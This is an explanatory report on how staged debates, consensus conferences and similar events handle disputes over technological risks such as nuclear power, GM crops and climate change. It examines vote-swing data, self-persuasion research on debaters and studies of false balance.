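# Public debates, citizen panels and adversarial collaborations on disputed technological risks

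## What are these events, and what would it mean for one to settle a dispute about risk?

Public debates, citizen panels and adversarial collaborations are organised ways of handling a disagreement about whether a technology is dangerous. Governments, foundations and researchers have used them in disputes over nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) crops, climate change, the electromagnetic fields around power lines and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Each centres on a risk claim, which is a statement that a technology has some probability of causing a stated harm. "This reactor has less than a one in ten thousand chance per year of melting its core" is a risk claim. So is "AI could cause human extinction", though much vaguer about the probability.

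The idea of a formal procedure for such disputes dates back at least to 1967, when the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed what journalists later nicknamed the science court. According to Jurs's *Science Court* (2010), Kantrowitz distrusted the usual committees of scientific advisers because their members often had preconceived ideas and little public accountability. He wanted opposing experts to argue before scientists from neighbouring fields. Other organisers had laypeople question the experts instead. The UK held its first national consensus conference, on how to regulate plant biotechnology, in London in November 1994. The 16 panel members ranged in age from a student taking A-levels to a retired engineer, and one flew airliners while another swept roads, according to the Open University's *Consensus conferences*.

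The main formats differ in who speaks, who judges, what comes out at the end and how long it all takes.

| Format | Who speaks | Who judges | What it produces | Typical length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staged debate | Two sides, for and against a fixed motion | The audience, by voting before and after | A winner and a vote swing (the change in each side's share) | Under two hours |
| Science court | Opposing experts, who cross-examine each other | Scientist judges, on facts only | A statement of agreed and disputed facts | Unknown: nobody has run the full 1970s design |
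| Public inquiry | Developers, objectors and expert witnesses, often through lawyers | An inspector or a judge | A report, usually with a recommendation to ministers | Weeks to years |
| Consensus conference | Experts, in answer to about 15 lay citizens | The lay citizens | A joint written report | A few days in public, after preparatory weekends |
| Deliberative poll | A random sample of citizens, with experts on hand | Nobody; each member fills in the same survey before and after | Two sets of survey results | Often a weekend |
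| National debate | Anyone who turns up, plus campaigners and experts | Organisers summarise, ministers decide | A report to government | Weeks to months |
| Adversarial collaboration | Researchers who disagree | The researchers, using a test or set of questions they designed together | A joint paper | Months to years |

Staged debates are the most tightly timed of these events. In the American series Open to Debate, formerly Intelligence Squared US, each speaker has seven minutes to open and two to close, according to the Rosenkranz Foundation's *Open to Debate*. The moderator John Donvan told Slate (2015) that the whole debate lasts about an hour and 45 minutes. The audience votes before and after, and the side that gains more support between the two votes wins (Open to Debate, *What Is The Oxford-Style Debate Format?*). A side can therefore win even if most of the audience still disagrees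 with it.

National debates are far looser. In Britain's 2003 GM Nation? debate, the public attended some 670 meetings, and most attendees were self-selected. *Discriminating Citizens*, by Evans and Plows, describes how the organisers tried to offset this by recruiting 77 people to fit demographic criteria and dividing them into ten discussion groups. Like the consensus conference and the deliberative poll, these groups were a kind of mini-public, a small group of citizens chosen to reflect the population and asked to deliberate.

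### The facts of a risk and the acceptance of it

A dispute about risk has a factual part (how likely is the harm, and how bad would it be?) and a value part (how much risk is acceptable, and who should bear it?). In *The Science Court* (1993), the sociologist Allan Mazur illustrates the difference with nuclear power. Scientists may be well placed to judge how many cancers a given amount of radiation would cause in a population, but they have no special wisdom about how many a society should accept in return for its electricity.

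A current American dispute over radiation rules is a numerical example of this. By July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was proposing to drop a 50-year-old principle that nuclear sites must keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable". *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) reported that maximum doses would stay the same. The maximum for a member of the public is 100 millirem a year above background. A millirem is a unit of radiation dose, and the average American receives about 620 a year from natural and human-made sources. *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) gives the NRC's estimate that 100 millirem a year would raise a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20% to 20.35%.

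That estimate belongs to the factual part. It may be wrong, but whether it is wrong doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. It amounts to about one extra cancer death for every 290 people who received the full dose every year. Whether that risk is tolerable is a value question, and so is whether it matters that the extra deaths would occur among the plant's neighbours while everyone on the grid gets the electricity.

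Under the proposal, operators would not have to reduce a public dose that was already below 25 millirem a year. If risk rises in proportion to dose, as the NRC's model assumes, exposure to 25 millirem a year would cause about one extra death per 1,100 people. Someone could accept these figures and still want operators to have to reduce doses below that level. The NRC itself has used more than one threshold for acceptable risk. Its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Reactor Risk* cites a 1986 goal that a normally operating plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying of cancer from other causes. If that risk is 20%, the goal allows an increase of 0.02 percentage points, less than a quarter of what 25 millirem a year would add. The comparison is rough, because the goal covers the neighbours in general, while a dose threshold has to cover the most exposed person among them. But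 the NRC could not decide which threshold to use by measuring radiation.

The factual part is also hard to settle. A presidential order of May 2025 called the proportional model "flawed", but the NRC kept it, saying that no alternative had enough agreement behind it. Doses this low are very hard to study. In *Science and Its Limits*, written in the 1980s, the physicist Alvin Weinberg pointed out that clearly demonstrating mutations from 100 millirem would take many millions of mice, and that applying the result to people would still be uncertain. He used the term trans-science for such questions, which look factual but which science cannot answer with any precision.

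His other case was rare reactor accidents. A 1975 study gave a median estimate of 5 core melts per 100,000 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted after the industry had accumulated only about 700 reactor-years with that broad type of reactor. Some 1,500 more reactor-years then passed without another melt. If the true rate had been 1 in 1,000, twenty times the 1975 estimate, the chance of no melt in those 1,500 reactor-years would still have been 0.999 to the power of 1,500, or about 22%. An expert in the 1980s could therefore reasonably have feared the higher rate, and cross-examination could not have made up for the lack of operating experience.

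Some critics deny that anyone can separate the factual questions from the value questions. Jurs collects their objections to the science court, including Barry Casper's argument that choosing which factual questions are significant already depends on political and value judgements. Mazur, who helped draft the science court plan, called this a red herring. In the small trials that he and Kantrowitz ran at universities, people could always ask whether leaked chemicals had made the neighbours ill without first deciding what anyone owed them.

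Both men seem to be right, but about different steps. The NRC's figure counts deaths from cancer, and someone who cared more about non-fatal cancers, or about children living close to the fence, would have asked for a different figure. But once people have chosen the question, the answer doesn't depend on their preferences.

The division affects who should take part. Evans and Plows argue that the technical phase of a decision needs everyone with relevant expertise, including self-taught activists, and that the political phase belongs to citizens in general. The division also limits what a purely factual hearing can achieve. Kantrowitz (1977), in *Science Court Experiment*, stated explicitly that his court would make no recommendations about public action. But the National Academies' *Communicating Science Effectively* (2017) notes that the moral and social implications of a technology are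 often more contentious than the scientific findings. In those cases, agreement on the facts may leave most of the dispute unresolved.

### Resolution, closure and two kinds of legitimacy

"Settled" is ambiguous, and so is the scholarly term "closure". The philosopher Tom Beauchamp observes in *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987) that ordinary usage doesn't distinguish a controversy that ends in a final resolution from one that merely stops. To avoid confusion, this report uses "resolution" when the parties to a factual dispute come to share a belief because of evidence or argument, and "closure" when a dispute ends in practice, through decision, exhaustion or events, whether or not anyone changed their mind.

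Legitimacy also has two meanings. A concern is legitimate if serious people may hold it and institutions should answer it, while a decision is legitimate if people accept that the authorities made it properly, even if they dislike it.

Any of the four can occur without the others. Suppose a company wants to build a reactor outside a town, and some residents fear it will leak radioactive water into the river.

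- Scientists for the company and for the residents run a test together and agree that any leak would be tiny. Officials now feel free to ignore the subject. The residents keep blocking the access road, because they object to any added dose at all and think the planning process is rigged. This is resolution alone.
- The company's bank withdraws its loan and the project dies. Nobody has revised an estimate, officials still think the worry silly, and the authorities never reached a decision that anyone could accept or reject. This is closure alone.
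- A parliamentary committee gives the residents' expert an afternoon to testify. Newspapers start to describe the leak as an open question, and the regulator starts to answer letters about it. Estimates stay where they were, the fight over the licence goes on, and neither side trusts the regulator to decide it fairly. The concern has gained legitimacy and nothing else has happened.
- The town holds a referendum and narrowly approves the plant. The losers agree that the vote was fair. They also still expect a leak, which the winners still regard as a fantasy, and they begin to campaign for a second vote. Here only the decision has legitimacy.

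Real events have a mix of effects, which can work against each other. A hearing that legitimises worry about the leak may leave people less willing to accept the licence when it is issued.

### Whose beliefs, and which ones

Asking whether an event "changed minds" is also too simple, because a mind can change in several ways. Someone in the audience at a debate on the reactor may revise her estimate of the chance of a leak, or keep that estimate but hold it with less confidence. She may change her view of how far experts agree, which is a belief about people rather than about reactors. She may give the issue a higher or lower priority, or become readier to accept whatever the authorities decide. A vote on a motion such as "This town should welcome the reactor" combines all of these changes in one number.

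The same five things could change in other people too, though the changes would probably differ between groups. Speakers usually know the arguments already and have reputations to protect, so it would be surprising if they changed sides. They might still lose some confidence or discover that they had misread their opponents. Lay panel members often start without a firm view, so their beliefs have more room to change, and spending days in the process could also affect how fair they think it is.

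People who attend in person hear the arguments, but they have usually chosen to come, so their reactions may be a poor guide to anyone else's. Most of the wider public will hear only that the event took place, who appeared and perhaps who won. That gives them little basis for revising a probability, but it may change how divided they think the experts are or how urgent the matter seems. Experts who did not attend could revise their beliefs if the event produced new evidence. Without any, they might still decide the topic is worth a grant application. Officials are most likely to change their priorities and what they are willing to accept. A minister may put a risk on the agenda, or feel bound by a panel's report, without changing their view of the danger.

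### Error correction or standing?

People who organise these events mostly believe that structured argument corrects error. They think ordinary controversy makes it hard to find out who is right, because experts talk past each other, scientists let their politics affect their factual claims, and the side with more money is louder. *How to Win at Intelligence Squared US* (Open to Debate, 2022) estimates that corporations spend $34 arguing their case for every $1 spent by public interest groups and unions, and suggests that a more even contest might lead to better policy. It concedes that lawmakers face pressures that an anonymous voter in an auditorium does not.

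Rules are supposed to help by giving both sides equal time, requiring them to answer the strongest objection, and leaving a record that outsiders can check. Mazur's work on a dispute over high-voltage power lines offers some support for this. The opposing scientists had testified at the same hearings but had never dealt with one another directly. When he made them exchange written claims, they turned out to disagree about less than anyone had thought.

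Sceptics think these events mostly lend legitimacy to a worry or to a decision already made. An invitation to a prominent stage gives a speaker credibility, whatever they then say. Giving two positions equal time can create false balance if one has far more support among experts or in the evidence. A government that has made its choice can consult the public and then cite the consultation in its defence. Evans and Plows note that critics of genetics often cite public concern to justify their own stance, and that scientists and activists who seek publicity are no longer trying to persuade each other but to win over outsiders. Some opponents of the science court feared that its verdicts would acquire a "false validity" and discourage further research.

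Mazur's experience also gives the sceptics some support. In every trial, the side that was losing the policy fight wanted the hearing, and he had to prod the side that was winning. If participants had seen the hearing mainly as a way to find the truth, their eagerness should have depended on their confidence in the evidence, not on their political position. This is good evidence about motives but weaker evidence about effects, since people who take part for tactical reasons can still learn something, as some of his participants did.

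The two accounts predict different things. If argument corrects error, opponents should end up closer together than they began, they should move toward the better-supported claim rather than the better speaker, and the change should last after the event. If the events mainly confer standing, then press coverage, funding and official attention should rise while estimates of the risk barely move, and this should happen about as much after poor arguments as after good ones. A single event could fit both accounts if a panel of 16 learned a great deal while millions of others noticed only that the government took the subject seriously. Conferring standing can also be good. Some worries deserve more of it than they have, and a decision that its opponents regard as fairly made has value even when it persuades none of them.

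## Do staged debates change the minds of the people who watch or take part?

Changed minds are easiest to look for in staged debates, because the organisers count votes before and after. Open to Debate has done this at more than 100 debates since 2006. Two or three experts argue each side. They make opening statements, spend about half an hour answering each other, the moderator and the audience, and then make closing statements. People in the hall vote "for", "against" or "undecided" on a keypad (by 2020, on a phone).

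The side with the larger vote swing wins. Donvan, the moderator, told an audience in early 2009 that what counts is "the dynamic of how the room moved", according to Open to Debate's transcript. This rule gives an unpopular position a fair chance, and arguably an advantage, because a side that starts with 80% of the vote can gain at most 20 points, while its opponents can gain at least 80.

The table shows four of the debates. The 2007 figures come from *The climate's just perfect for a debate* (Henican, 2007), a column on the website of the series' funder. The other figures come from the organiser's transcripts.

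| Motion | For | Against | Undecided | Winner | Winner's vote swing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global warming is not a crisis (2007) | 30% → 46% | 57% → 42% | 13% → 12% | For | 16 points |
| Major reductions in carbon emissions are not worth the money (2009) | 16% → 42% | 49% → 48% | 35% → 10% | For | 26 points |
| Genetically modify food (2014) | 32% → 60% | 30% → 31% | 38% → 9% | For | 28 points |
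| It's time to expand nuclear power (2020) | 49% → 47% | 21% → 42% | 30% → 11% | Against | 21 points |

In two of the four debates, the winning side still had fewer votes than the losing side at the end. Opponents of nuclear power won in 2020, for example, although supporters outnumbered them by 47% to 42% in the final vote. Anyone who heard only that the opponents won would probably assume that most of the audience agreed with them.

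### Who changed their vote?

A vote swing is a net change, so people who switch in opposite directions cancel out. The total number of people who changed their vote can be much larger than the swing.

The vote totals from the GM food debate don't show how many people switched sides. With the audience scaled to 100 people, the simplest explanation is that 28 undecided people came to support GM food, one came to oppose it, and the other 71 voted the same way twice. Van Eenennaam (2024), an animal scientist who argued for the motion, reads the result this way and writes that the opponents' views did not change at all. She may be right, but the totals would be the same if ten opponents and 18 undecided people had come to support GM food while another 11 undecided people came to oppose it.

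The totals are consistent with anything from 29 to 100 people changing their votes, though the upper extreme is implausible. For everyone in the hall to have changed, all 30 opponents and 30 of the undecided would have had to move to "for", 23 supporters and the other eight undecided people to "against", and nine supporters to "undecided".

Undecided voters could also account for the winners' gains in the 2009 and 2020 debates. In the 2007 climate debate, however, the side that denied a crisis gained 16 points, and only 13% of the audience had been undecided. Even if all of them joined that side, at least 3% of the audience must have switched from the other side, and the simplest explanation is that about 15% did. In 2009, the series' founder, Robert Rosenkranz, recalled this as probably the biggest change of opinion at any of its debates.

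This reasoning assumes that the same people voted both times, but they can't all have done so. The blog post *The East Side Debate* reproduces the results to two decimal places. Before the debate, 29.88% were for, 57.32% against and 12.80% undecided; afterwards, the figures were 46.22%, 42.22% and 11.56%. These percentages are precise enough to work out how many people voted. The auditorium holds 258 people (May, 2021), and the only totals up to 258 that fit the percentages are 164 voters before the debate and 225 after it.

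| Vote in 2007, in people | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not a crisis | 49 | 104 |
| Crisis | 94 | 95 |
| Undecided | 21 | 26 |
| Total | 164 | 225 |

So the "crisis" side gained one vote, even though its share fell by 15 points. At least 61 people voted only the second time, perhaps because they arrived late or ignored their keypads at first. If 55 of them denied a crisis, one affirmed it and five were undecided, the totals could have shifted this way without anyone changing their vote.

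That split is hard to believe. If the extra voters had resembled the first 164, only about 18 of them would have denied a crisis, and at least eight people in the hall would have had to switch sides. Some movement toward the sceptics is therefore by far the most likely explanation, but the published figures don't prove it or show how large it was.

### What were they voting about?

People can also change their vote without changing their beliefs about a risk. In a 2007 debate, the novelist Michael Crichton, the meteorologist Richard Lindzen and the biogeographer Philip Stott faced three climate scientists. Revkin (2007) pointed out in *Global Meltdown* that Crichton and Lindzen readily agreed that human-generated greenhouse gases warm the earth. The two sides disagreed largely about the word "crisis", which Richard Somerville, one of the scientists, defined as a turning point. Crichton replied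 that 30,000 people a day were dying of the diseases of poverty and that the world seemed to prefer worrying about the distant future. Someone who found this convincing could have changed their vote because their priorities had changed, while still expecting the same amount of warming.

The vote in the GM debate was similarly ambiguous. Margaret Mellon, who spoke against the motion, said she did not want to ban genetic engineering or abandon research on it. Her main complaint was that after 30 years it had delivered far less than its developers had promised. She mentioned long-term safety concerns but also cited the American Cancer Society as accepting that current products were safe. People could have voted for her side because they thought the technology was dangerous or merely because they thought it was overrated.

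The debate left a factual dispute about pesticides roughly where it began. Robert Fraley of Monsanto said that GM crops had reduced pesticide use. His opponent Charles Benbrook replied that farmers had avoided about 100 million pounds of insecticide since 1996 but had applied more than 600 million extra pounds of herbicide. Fraley then claimed in his closing statement that, without GM crops, farmers would add about 100 million pounds of herbicides and insecticides every year. The audience voted after the two-minute closing statements. To judge between the two men, it would have needed to know what each was counting, over what period, and what farmers would otherwise have sprayed.

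In the nuclear debate, Arjun Makhijani and Gregory Jaczko, a former chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, argued against expansion mainly on the grounds of cost and delay. Jaczko said in closing that there were safety issues "which we haven't really touched on". Their 21-point swing is therefore poor evidence that the debate made anyone more afraid of a meltdown.

The organisers' instructions add to the problem. In the GM debate, Donvan first asked people whether they agreed with the motion "as you come in off the street". According to Open to Debate, he introduced the second vote as the time to learn "which side has argued the best", but then asked people to vote on the motion again. He used almost the same words in 2020. Some people presumably voted on the motion both times, while others used the second vote to reward the better performance. In 2009 Donvan also read out the first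 result just before the second vote, so anyone who wanted to help a particular team win knew how the audience had first voted.

Other debates on nuclear power had different outcomes. In Sydney, after the Fukushima accident, support rose from 35.1% to 51.4%, while opposition rose only from 30.6% to 31.6% (Atomic Insights' *Winning a debate in Sydney*). At Stanford, the physicists Steven Chu and Burton Richter argued for a nuclear renaissance. NRDC's *Does the World Need a Nuclear Renaissance?*, written by one of their opponents, quotes a journalist's verdict that the audience was "unmoved". Nine people had moved one way and eight the other (Atomic Insights' *Precourt Energy Efficiency Center asks "Does The World Need a Nuclear Renaissance?"*).

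One audience moved toward nuclear power, one moved away from it and one did not shift. The motions, speakers and years differed, and a change in the economics of solar power between the Sydney and New York debates could justify different verdicts. Still, if these debates reliably moved people toward the better-supported position, their results would probably agree more.

### What happened in more than 100 debates

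A large sample from the series is better evidence than a few famous debates, which might be unrepresentative. The political scientist Lee Drutman analysed 119 of the series' debates for Open to Debate. He excluded undecided voters and calculated the share of the remaining votes that supported the motion before and after each debate. On average, this share moved 10.3 percentage points toward the winning side.

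The ranking of the debates depends on the measure used. By raw vote swing, the GM debate had the biggest change of the four in the first table and the 2007 climate debate the smallest. By Drutman's measure, the GM debate had the smallest change. Before that debate, 62 of every 100 voters had decided, and 32 of them supported GM food. Afterwards, 91 had decided and 60 supported it, so supporters' share of the decided votes rose by only 14 points. The equivalent changes were about 22 points in the 2009 debate on carbon cuts, 18 in the 2007 climate debate and 17 in the nuclear debate. Both measures are valid. The organiser's rule gives a side full credit for winning over the undecided, while Drutman's measures how the balance between the two camps changed.

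His average shift toward the winner is also almost bound to be positive, even if audiences move in random directions, because the winner is by definition the side that gained more. The average is evidence that people change their votes, but not that they move toward the truth.

Drutman's comparison between subjects is more informative. The median shift was 15.3 points for debates on science and technology and 7.6 points for debates on politics. He suggests that audiences know less about science and technology and so have fewer strong opinions, and that these subjects overlap less with party positions. This is encouraging for debates on technological risks, because people without strong opinions can still be persuaded by evidence. But people who changed their minds this easily in 105 minutes might change them back after the next article or conversation.

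Drutman also found that popular positions tended to lose support and unpopular ones to gain it, and concluded that an apparent consensus at the start is often illusory. Some of this is arithmetic, since a side that starts with 90% of the votes has little room to gain more. However, that limit applies to every subject, and he found the pattern much weaker in debates on politics and economics. On science and technology, a large initial majority in these audiences does seem to include many people who are not very attached to their view.

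Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, studied the transcripts of 108 debates to see what the winners do differently. They identified the words that distinguished each side's opening statements, then tracked how much the speakers used their own or their opponents' words in the discussion. They also looked for new words that one side introduced during the discussion and the other took up at least twice.

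Eventual winners took up more of their opponents' new points than losers did. To check whether this meant that losers were controlling the conversation, annotators read a sample of 50 apparent cases. They judged that 13 were not real shared points and four were unclear. In 26 of the remaining 33, the speaker had taken up the opponent's point to challenge it. Winners therefore seem to answer the other side more.

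The effect is modest, though. A model using these features picked the winner 63% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Counting applause and laughter did almost as well, at 60%. Winning teams got more laughs during the discussion, although both sides got about the same reaction to their opening statements.

In *Winning on the Merits*, Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the content of arguments from their style. In their example, a debate on abolishing the death penalty, discussing the execution of innocent people helps the abolitionists regardless of phrasing, while discussing the details of a gruesome murder helps the other side. Their model divided each of 118 debates into topics, inferred whether each topic was strong or weak for each side, and combined this with features of the language. It predicted the winner 74% of the time, compared with 66% using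 language features alone.

Winners used topics that the model classed as strong slightly more often than losers did (59.5% of the time against 54.5%). This comparison is partly circular, because the model learned what "strong" meant from who had won. But human raters who did not know the results also rated more of the winners' topics as strong (44.4% against 30.1%), which is evidence that winning does not depend on charm alone.

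This evidence falls well short of showing that the better-supported side wins. A "strong" argument here is one that persuades, and neither team of researchers checked whether the winners' claims were true. After the 2007 debate, Gavin Schmidt, one of the losing climate scientists, wrote on RealClimate that Lindzen, on the winning side, had argued that global warming stopped in 1998, a claim that even Crichton later acknowledged was lame. Schmidt thought that Crichton's attack on liberals with private jets and Stott's preacher-like delivery had beaten his own team's drier presentation. He was not a neutral witness, but he did not blame the audience much. He concluded that such debates were probably not worthwhile whoever won, because there was too little time to examine any disputed point properly.

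### How good is the before-and-after vote?

Drutman calls the audiences self-selected, and Wang and colleagues note that they are better educated than those of most public debates. People who spend an evening listening to both sides of an argument about carbon emissions may be unusually willing to change their minds, or to say that they have.

There is also no control group. Some people who pressed "undecided" at the door might have picked a side after an hour of reading about the subject, or just because they were asked twice. To isolate the debate's effect, researchers would have to randomly choose which invited people attended and ask both groups the same question. They would also have to ask again some weeks later to see whether any change lasted, because the series takes its last vote minutes after the closing statements.

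Such a vote can miss people who change their minds later, as the science presenter Bill Nye did. He was sceptical of GM crops when he attended the 2014 debate, and Shore Fire Media's *Bill Nye Kicks Off Intelligence Squared U.S.'s Spring Season* (2020) advertised his later change of mind. Nye told the audience at the nuclear debate that Fraley had been very compelling and had then invited him to Monsanto's headquarters in St Louis. He went, did more research, and attended a meeting between the company and people trying to protect monarch butterflies. He said that changing his mind took weeks or months and that "you don't do it in a weekend" (Open to Debate), but he still credited the debate with the change.

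If Nye was still unconvinced when he left the debate, a vote taken that night would have missed a real and lasting change of mind. It would also have given equal weight to someone who changed their mind but forgot the debate within days. Nye also toured Monsanto, which most people don't get to do, so it is hard to say how much of his change of mind was due to the debate itself.

The measure also depends on people voting honestly. Haro von Mogel (2014), in *Watch the Intelligence Squared GMO Debate*, reported that the Institute for Responsible Technology, a campaign group that opposes GM food, had sent its subscribers a voting "strategy" for the 2014 debate. The group encouraged them to vote for the other side beforehand and for their own side afterwards, so that they would appear to have changed their minds.

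Each person who uses the trick affects the margin twice. A false first vote raises the opponents' starting share, which reduces their gain, and lowers the starting share of the voter's own side, which increases its gain. The pro-GM side gained 28 points and its opponents gained 1, so 14 in every 100 people would have had to cheat to reverse the result, nearly half of those who said they were against GM food. The attempt had little chance anyway, because only votes in the New York hall counted and most of the subscribers were presumably elsewhere. The separate online vote finished 53% to 47% in favour of GM food.

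Closer debates would be more vulnerable to false first votes. Zhang and colleagues found that in 30% of debates the two sides' swings differed by less than ten points. In any of these, five such votes in every 100 could have reversed or at least tied the result. There is no sign that this has happened, but it would be hard to detect from vote totals, because a false first vote followed by a true second one looks the same as persuasion.

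Researchers have found much less persuasion in more controlled conditions. The University of Copenhagen's *How we can improve online political debates* (2025) describes experiments by Tobias Heide-Jørgensen, Gregory Eady and Anne Rasmussen with more than 3,000 people in the United States and the UK. An AI language model wrote counterarguments to each participant's views. The researchers varied how respectful these were and whether they relied on evidence, offered a compromise or signalled a party allegiance.

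Respectful, factual arguments that were open to compromise doubled the chance that participants would reply with a high-quality contribution of their own. The benefits held even when participants faced political opponents. But Rasmussen said there were no signs that people changed their minds, even when the arguments were good.

This study's design is stronger than the one behind the Open to Debate results, because the researchers controlled what people read and could compare versions. But its participants had already taken a position on a political question and were writing replies to defend it. The typical convert in the GM debate was probably someone with no fixed view who sat and listened. Drutman's figures also suggest that minds are harder to change on politics. The two sets of results are compatible if argument helps undecided people choose a side but rarely changes the minds of those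 who already have one.

In her closing statement at the 2014 debate in New York, Van Eenennaam used childhood vaccines and pasteurised milk as examples of science that no responsible parent would dispute. Ten years later she wrote that both had become controversial, and that science had won the debate but lost the war. This is little evidence of whether her audience stayed persuaded, because one evening could hardly have decided the views of a whole country. It does show how limited the reach of even a very successful debate can be.

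### What happens to the speakers?

The strongest evidence suggests that having to argue a case makes debaters less open to the other side, even though they hear its best arguments firsthand.

*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) reports field experiments with 473 participants from 58 countries at four international debating competitions, two in Munich and Rotterdam and two held online, in Amsterdam and London. Each debater is randomly assigned a side and has 15 minutes to prepare, with no research allowed. Because the sides are random, any average difference between the two groups' beliefs just before the debate must be due to the side they have to defend.

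The researchers asked debaters to estimate the probability that certain factual statements were true. Each statement, if true, would help one side. For a motion regretting freedom of movement in the European Union, for example, the statement was that more than 35% of UK respondents in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the border-free Schengen area. Debaters also estimated the chance that their side of the motion would win most of the parallel debates in other rooms, which measured their confidence in the case rather than in their own skill. Finally, they divided money between a neutral charity and one whose work aligned with one side.

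The researchers rewarded accuracy with lottery tickets to discourage posturing. If a debater reported a probability of r%, her ticket's chance of winning was 1 − (1 − r/100)² if the statement was true and 1 − (r/100)² if it was false. Suppose she thought the chance was 50% but reported 70% because that suited her side. Her ticket would win with probability 0.91 if the statement was true and 0.51 if it was false, which by her own estimate gave her a 71% chance of winning. Reporting 50% would have given her a 75% chance. The prize was €30 in the first two competitions and either €5 or €50 in the others.

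Debaters still came to believe what suited their side. The two sides differed by about a quarter of a standard deviation in both factual beliefs and confidence. If the answers roughly followed a bell curve, the average debater held a view more favourable to their own side than about 60% of their opponents did. The gap was only about a fifth of the average effect in laboratory studies, but it followed just 15 minutes of defending a randomly chosen position, and the larger prize did not significantly reduce it.

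The effect on donations was weak. An earlier version of the study (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2019), which had data from only two competitions, reported that debaters shifted money toward the charity on their own side. That result weakened when the researchers added more data, so the evidence that arguing changes what people think is true is stronger than the evidence that it changes how they donate.

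The gap was about the same after an hour of debate as before, although the researchers could not rule out a modest change in either direction. Debaters could list more arguments for the other side afterwards, so they had not simply ignored their opponents. Experienced and successful debaters had less biased factual beliefs, but they were just as overconfident about their side's case.

A more hopeful finding is that disagreements stemming from debaters' ordinary political views, which were unrelated to the sides they had drawn, shrank during the debates. Debaters did not have to defend these political differences, which suggests that exchanging arguments does persuade people, but less so when they have to win.

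Debating seems likely to make experts such as nuclear engineers and climate scientists more convinced of their own side too, though the competitions can't settle this. Schwardmann and colleagues found that self-persuasion came partly from spending more effort on arguments for one's own side, which experts also do when they prepare for a debate. Experts usually choose a side because they already believe it, and many have defended it for years. They may already be as convinced as they can be, in which case one more debate would do little harm. Or they may feel more pressure to persuade themselves, since they prepare for weeks and will have to live with what they said.

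Audiences should therefore be careful about treating a debater's confidence as evidence. A sincere speaker can still be surer of her position than she was before she was asked to argue for it. Organisers may make this worse by choosing persuasive speakers. In the competitions, debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side scored higher, so the people who do well at such events may tend to be those with the fewest doubts.

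At the end of the nuclear debate, while the votes came in, Donvan asked all four speakers whether their opponents had made any point that their own side should take seriously. Jaczko agreed that nobody should rule out nuclear power, but still thought it would not deliver. Makhijani said the debate had not changed his mind, although an earlier argument had changed it about solar power. Fourteen years before, his mentor had told him to stop being a naysayer and study the subject, and he had surprised himself by concluding that an economy without carbon or nuclear power was possible.

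Daniel Poneman, a former deputy secretary of energy who had argued for expansion, gave the most specific answer. He said both sides agreed that renewables could cheaply supply the first 10%, 20% or even 30% of electricity, but that how to handle transmission, backup power and periods of low wind was still unresolved. He wondered whether the four of them could get closer to agreement on those issues if they met privately and had proper analysis to work from.

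## Does debating a risk make it look more credible?

Some scientists refuse to debate certain opponents because they think the opponents would benefit even if they lost. Biologists have typically avoided debating creationists for this reason, according to Cornell Alumni Magazine. *Why I teach the controversy* describes the same objection to discussing intelligent design in science classes, that including it at all would lend it legitimacy.

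The argument has three steps:

1. Giving two positions equal time suggests that they have about equal support.
2. Audiences conclude that experts are divided.
3. The weaker position gains standing, whoever wins.

Skeptical Science's *Reasons to avoid false balance and fake debates* argues that people who watch two sides debate climate change come away with the impression that the debate is 50:50.

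If the argument is right, the effect of false balance depends on what most scientists think. Presenting the two sides as evenly matched should make the risk from climate change look more doubtful, since most climate scientists think it is real, and make the dangers of vaccines and GM foods look more credible, since most scientists think these are safe.

### Do audiences mistake equal time for equal support?

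Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, gave 393 Americans all the information they needed to avoid this mistake by telling them exactly how a panel of leading economists had responded to a statement. Each participant saw one of four statements, two of which had strong support. For example, 93% of the panel agreed that a carbon tax would be a cheaper way to cut emissions than policies such as fuel economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. The other two divided the panel. For example, 38% agreed that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and 36% disagreed.

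Some participants saw only the percentages. Others also read a short comment from one economist on each side. Koehler then asked how much the panel agreed, how likely two randomly chosen members were to share a view, and how many of 20 similar economists would agree with the statement. Participants could work out good answers from the percentages alone. For the carbon tax, for example, the chance that two economists shared a view was about 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02², or 87%.

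The comments still made people see less agreement among economists on the statements that most economists supported, but made little difference on the other two. People who read the comments were also less likely to think that economists agreed enough on the well-supported statements to guide government policy. The distortion was modest, with the difference between the two kinds of statement accounting for about 3% of the variation in perceived agreement that other factors left unexplained. It was weakest, and not statistically significant, when Koehler asked people how many of 20 more economists would agree. People may have understood the numbers fairly well and still come away with the impression that economists disagreed.

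His studies of film reviews support the same conclusion. All participants saw how many critics had liked or disliked each of ten films, and some also read excerpts from the most positive and most negative reviews. Those who read the excerpts distinguished less sharply between films that critics had liked and films that had divided them. The difference shrank by 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations in three studies. The effect was largest when participants had to rate each excerpt and so could not skip it.

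This change was small in practical terms: in the first study, the gap between the average scores people gave the good and the mediocre films fell from about 35 points out of 100 to 34. But when Koehler asked participants in the third study whether the critics had generally agreed, those who had read the extreme excerpts rated agreement about one standard deviation lower. That general impression is probably closer to what people remember from a debate.

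None of these studies was about science, but Imundo and Rapp (2021) ran three experiments on climate change. People who read a contrarian view thought that experts agreed less, even when the consensus view appeared beside it. Whether the contrarian had any expertise made no difference. People who then read a statement of most experts' position showed no such drop, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the consensus.

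This can be consistent with Koehler's results, even though his participants had the expert count in front of them and still misjudged it. He compared people who saw only the count with people who saw both the count and the comments. A statement of the consensus could more than offset a contrarian's comment and still work less well than it would alone.

Stating the consensus may also shift beliefs outside the laboratory. *Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment* describes a May 2026 study of brief doorstep conversations with 158 US residents. Unlike a debate, these conversations included no one arguing the other side.

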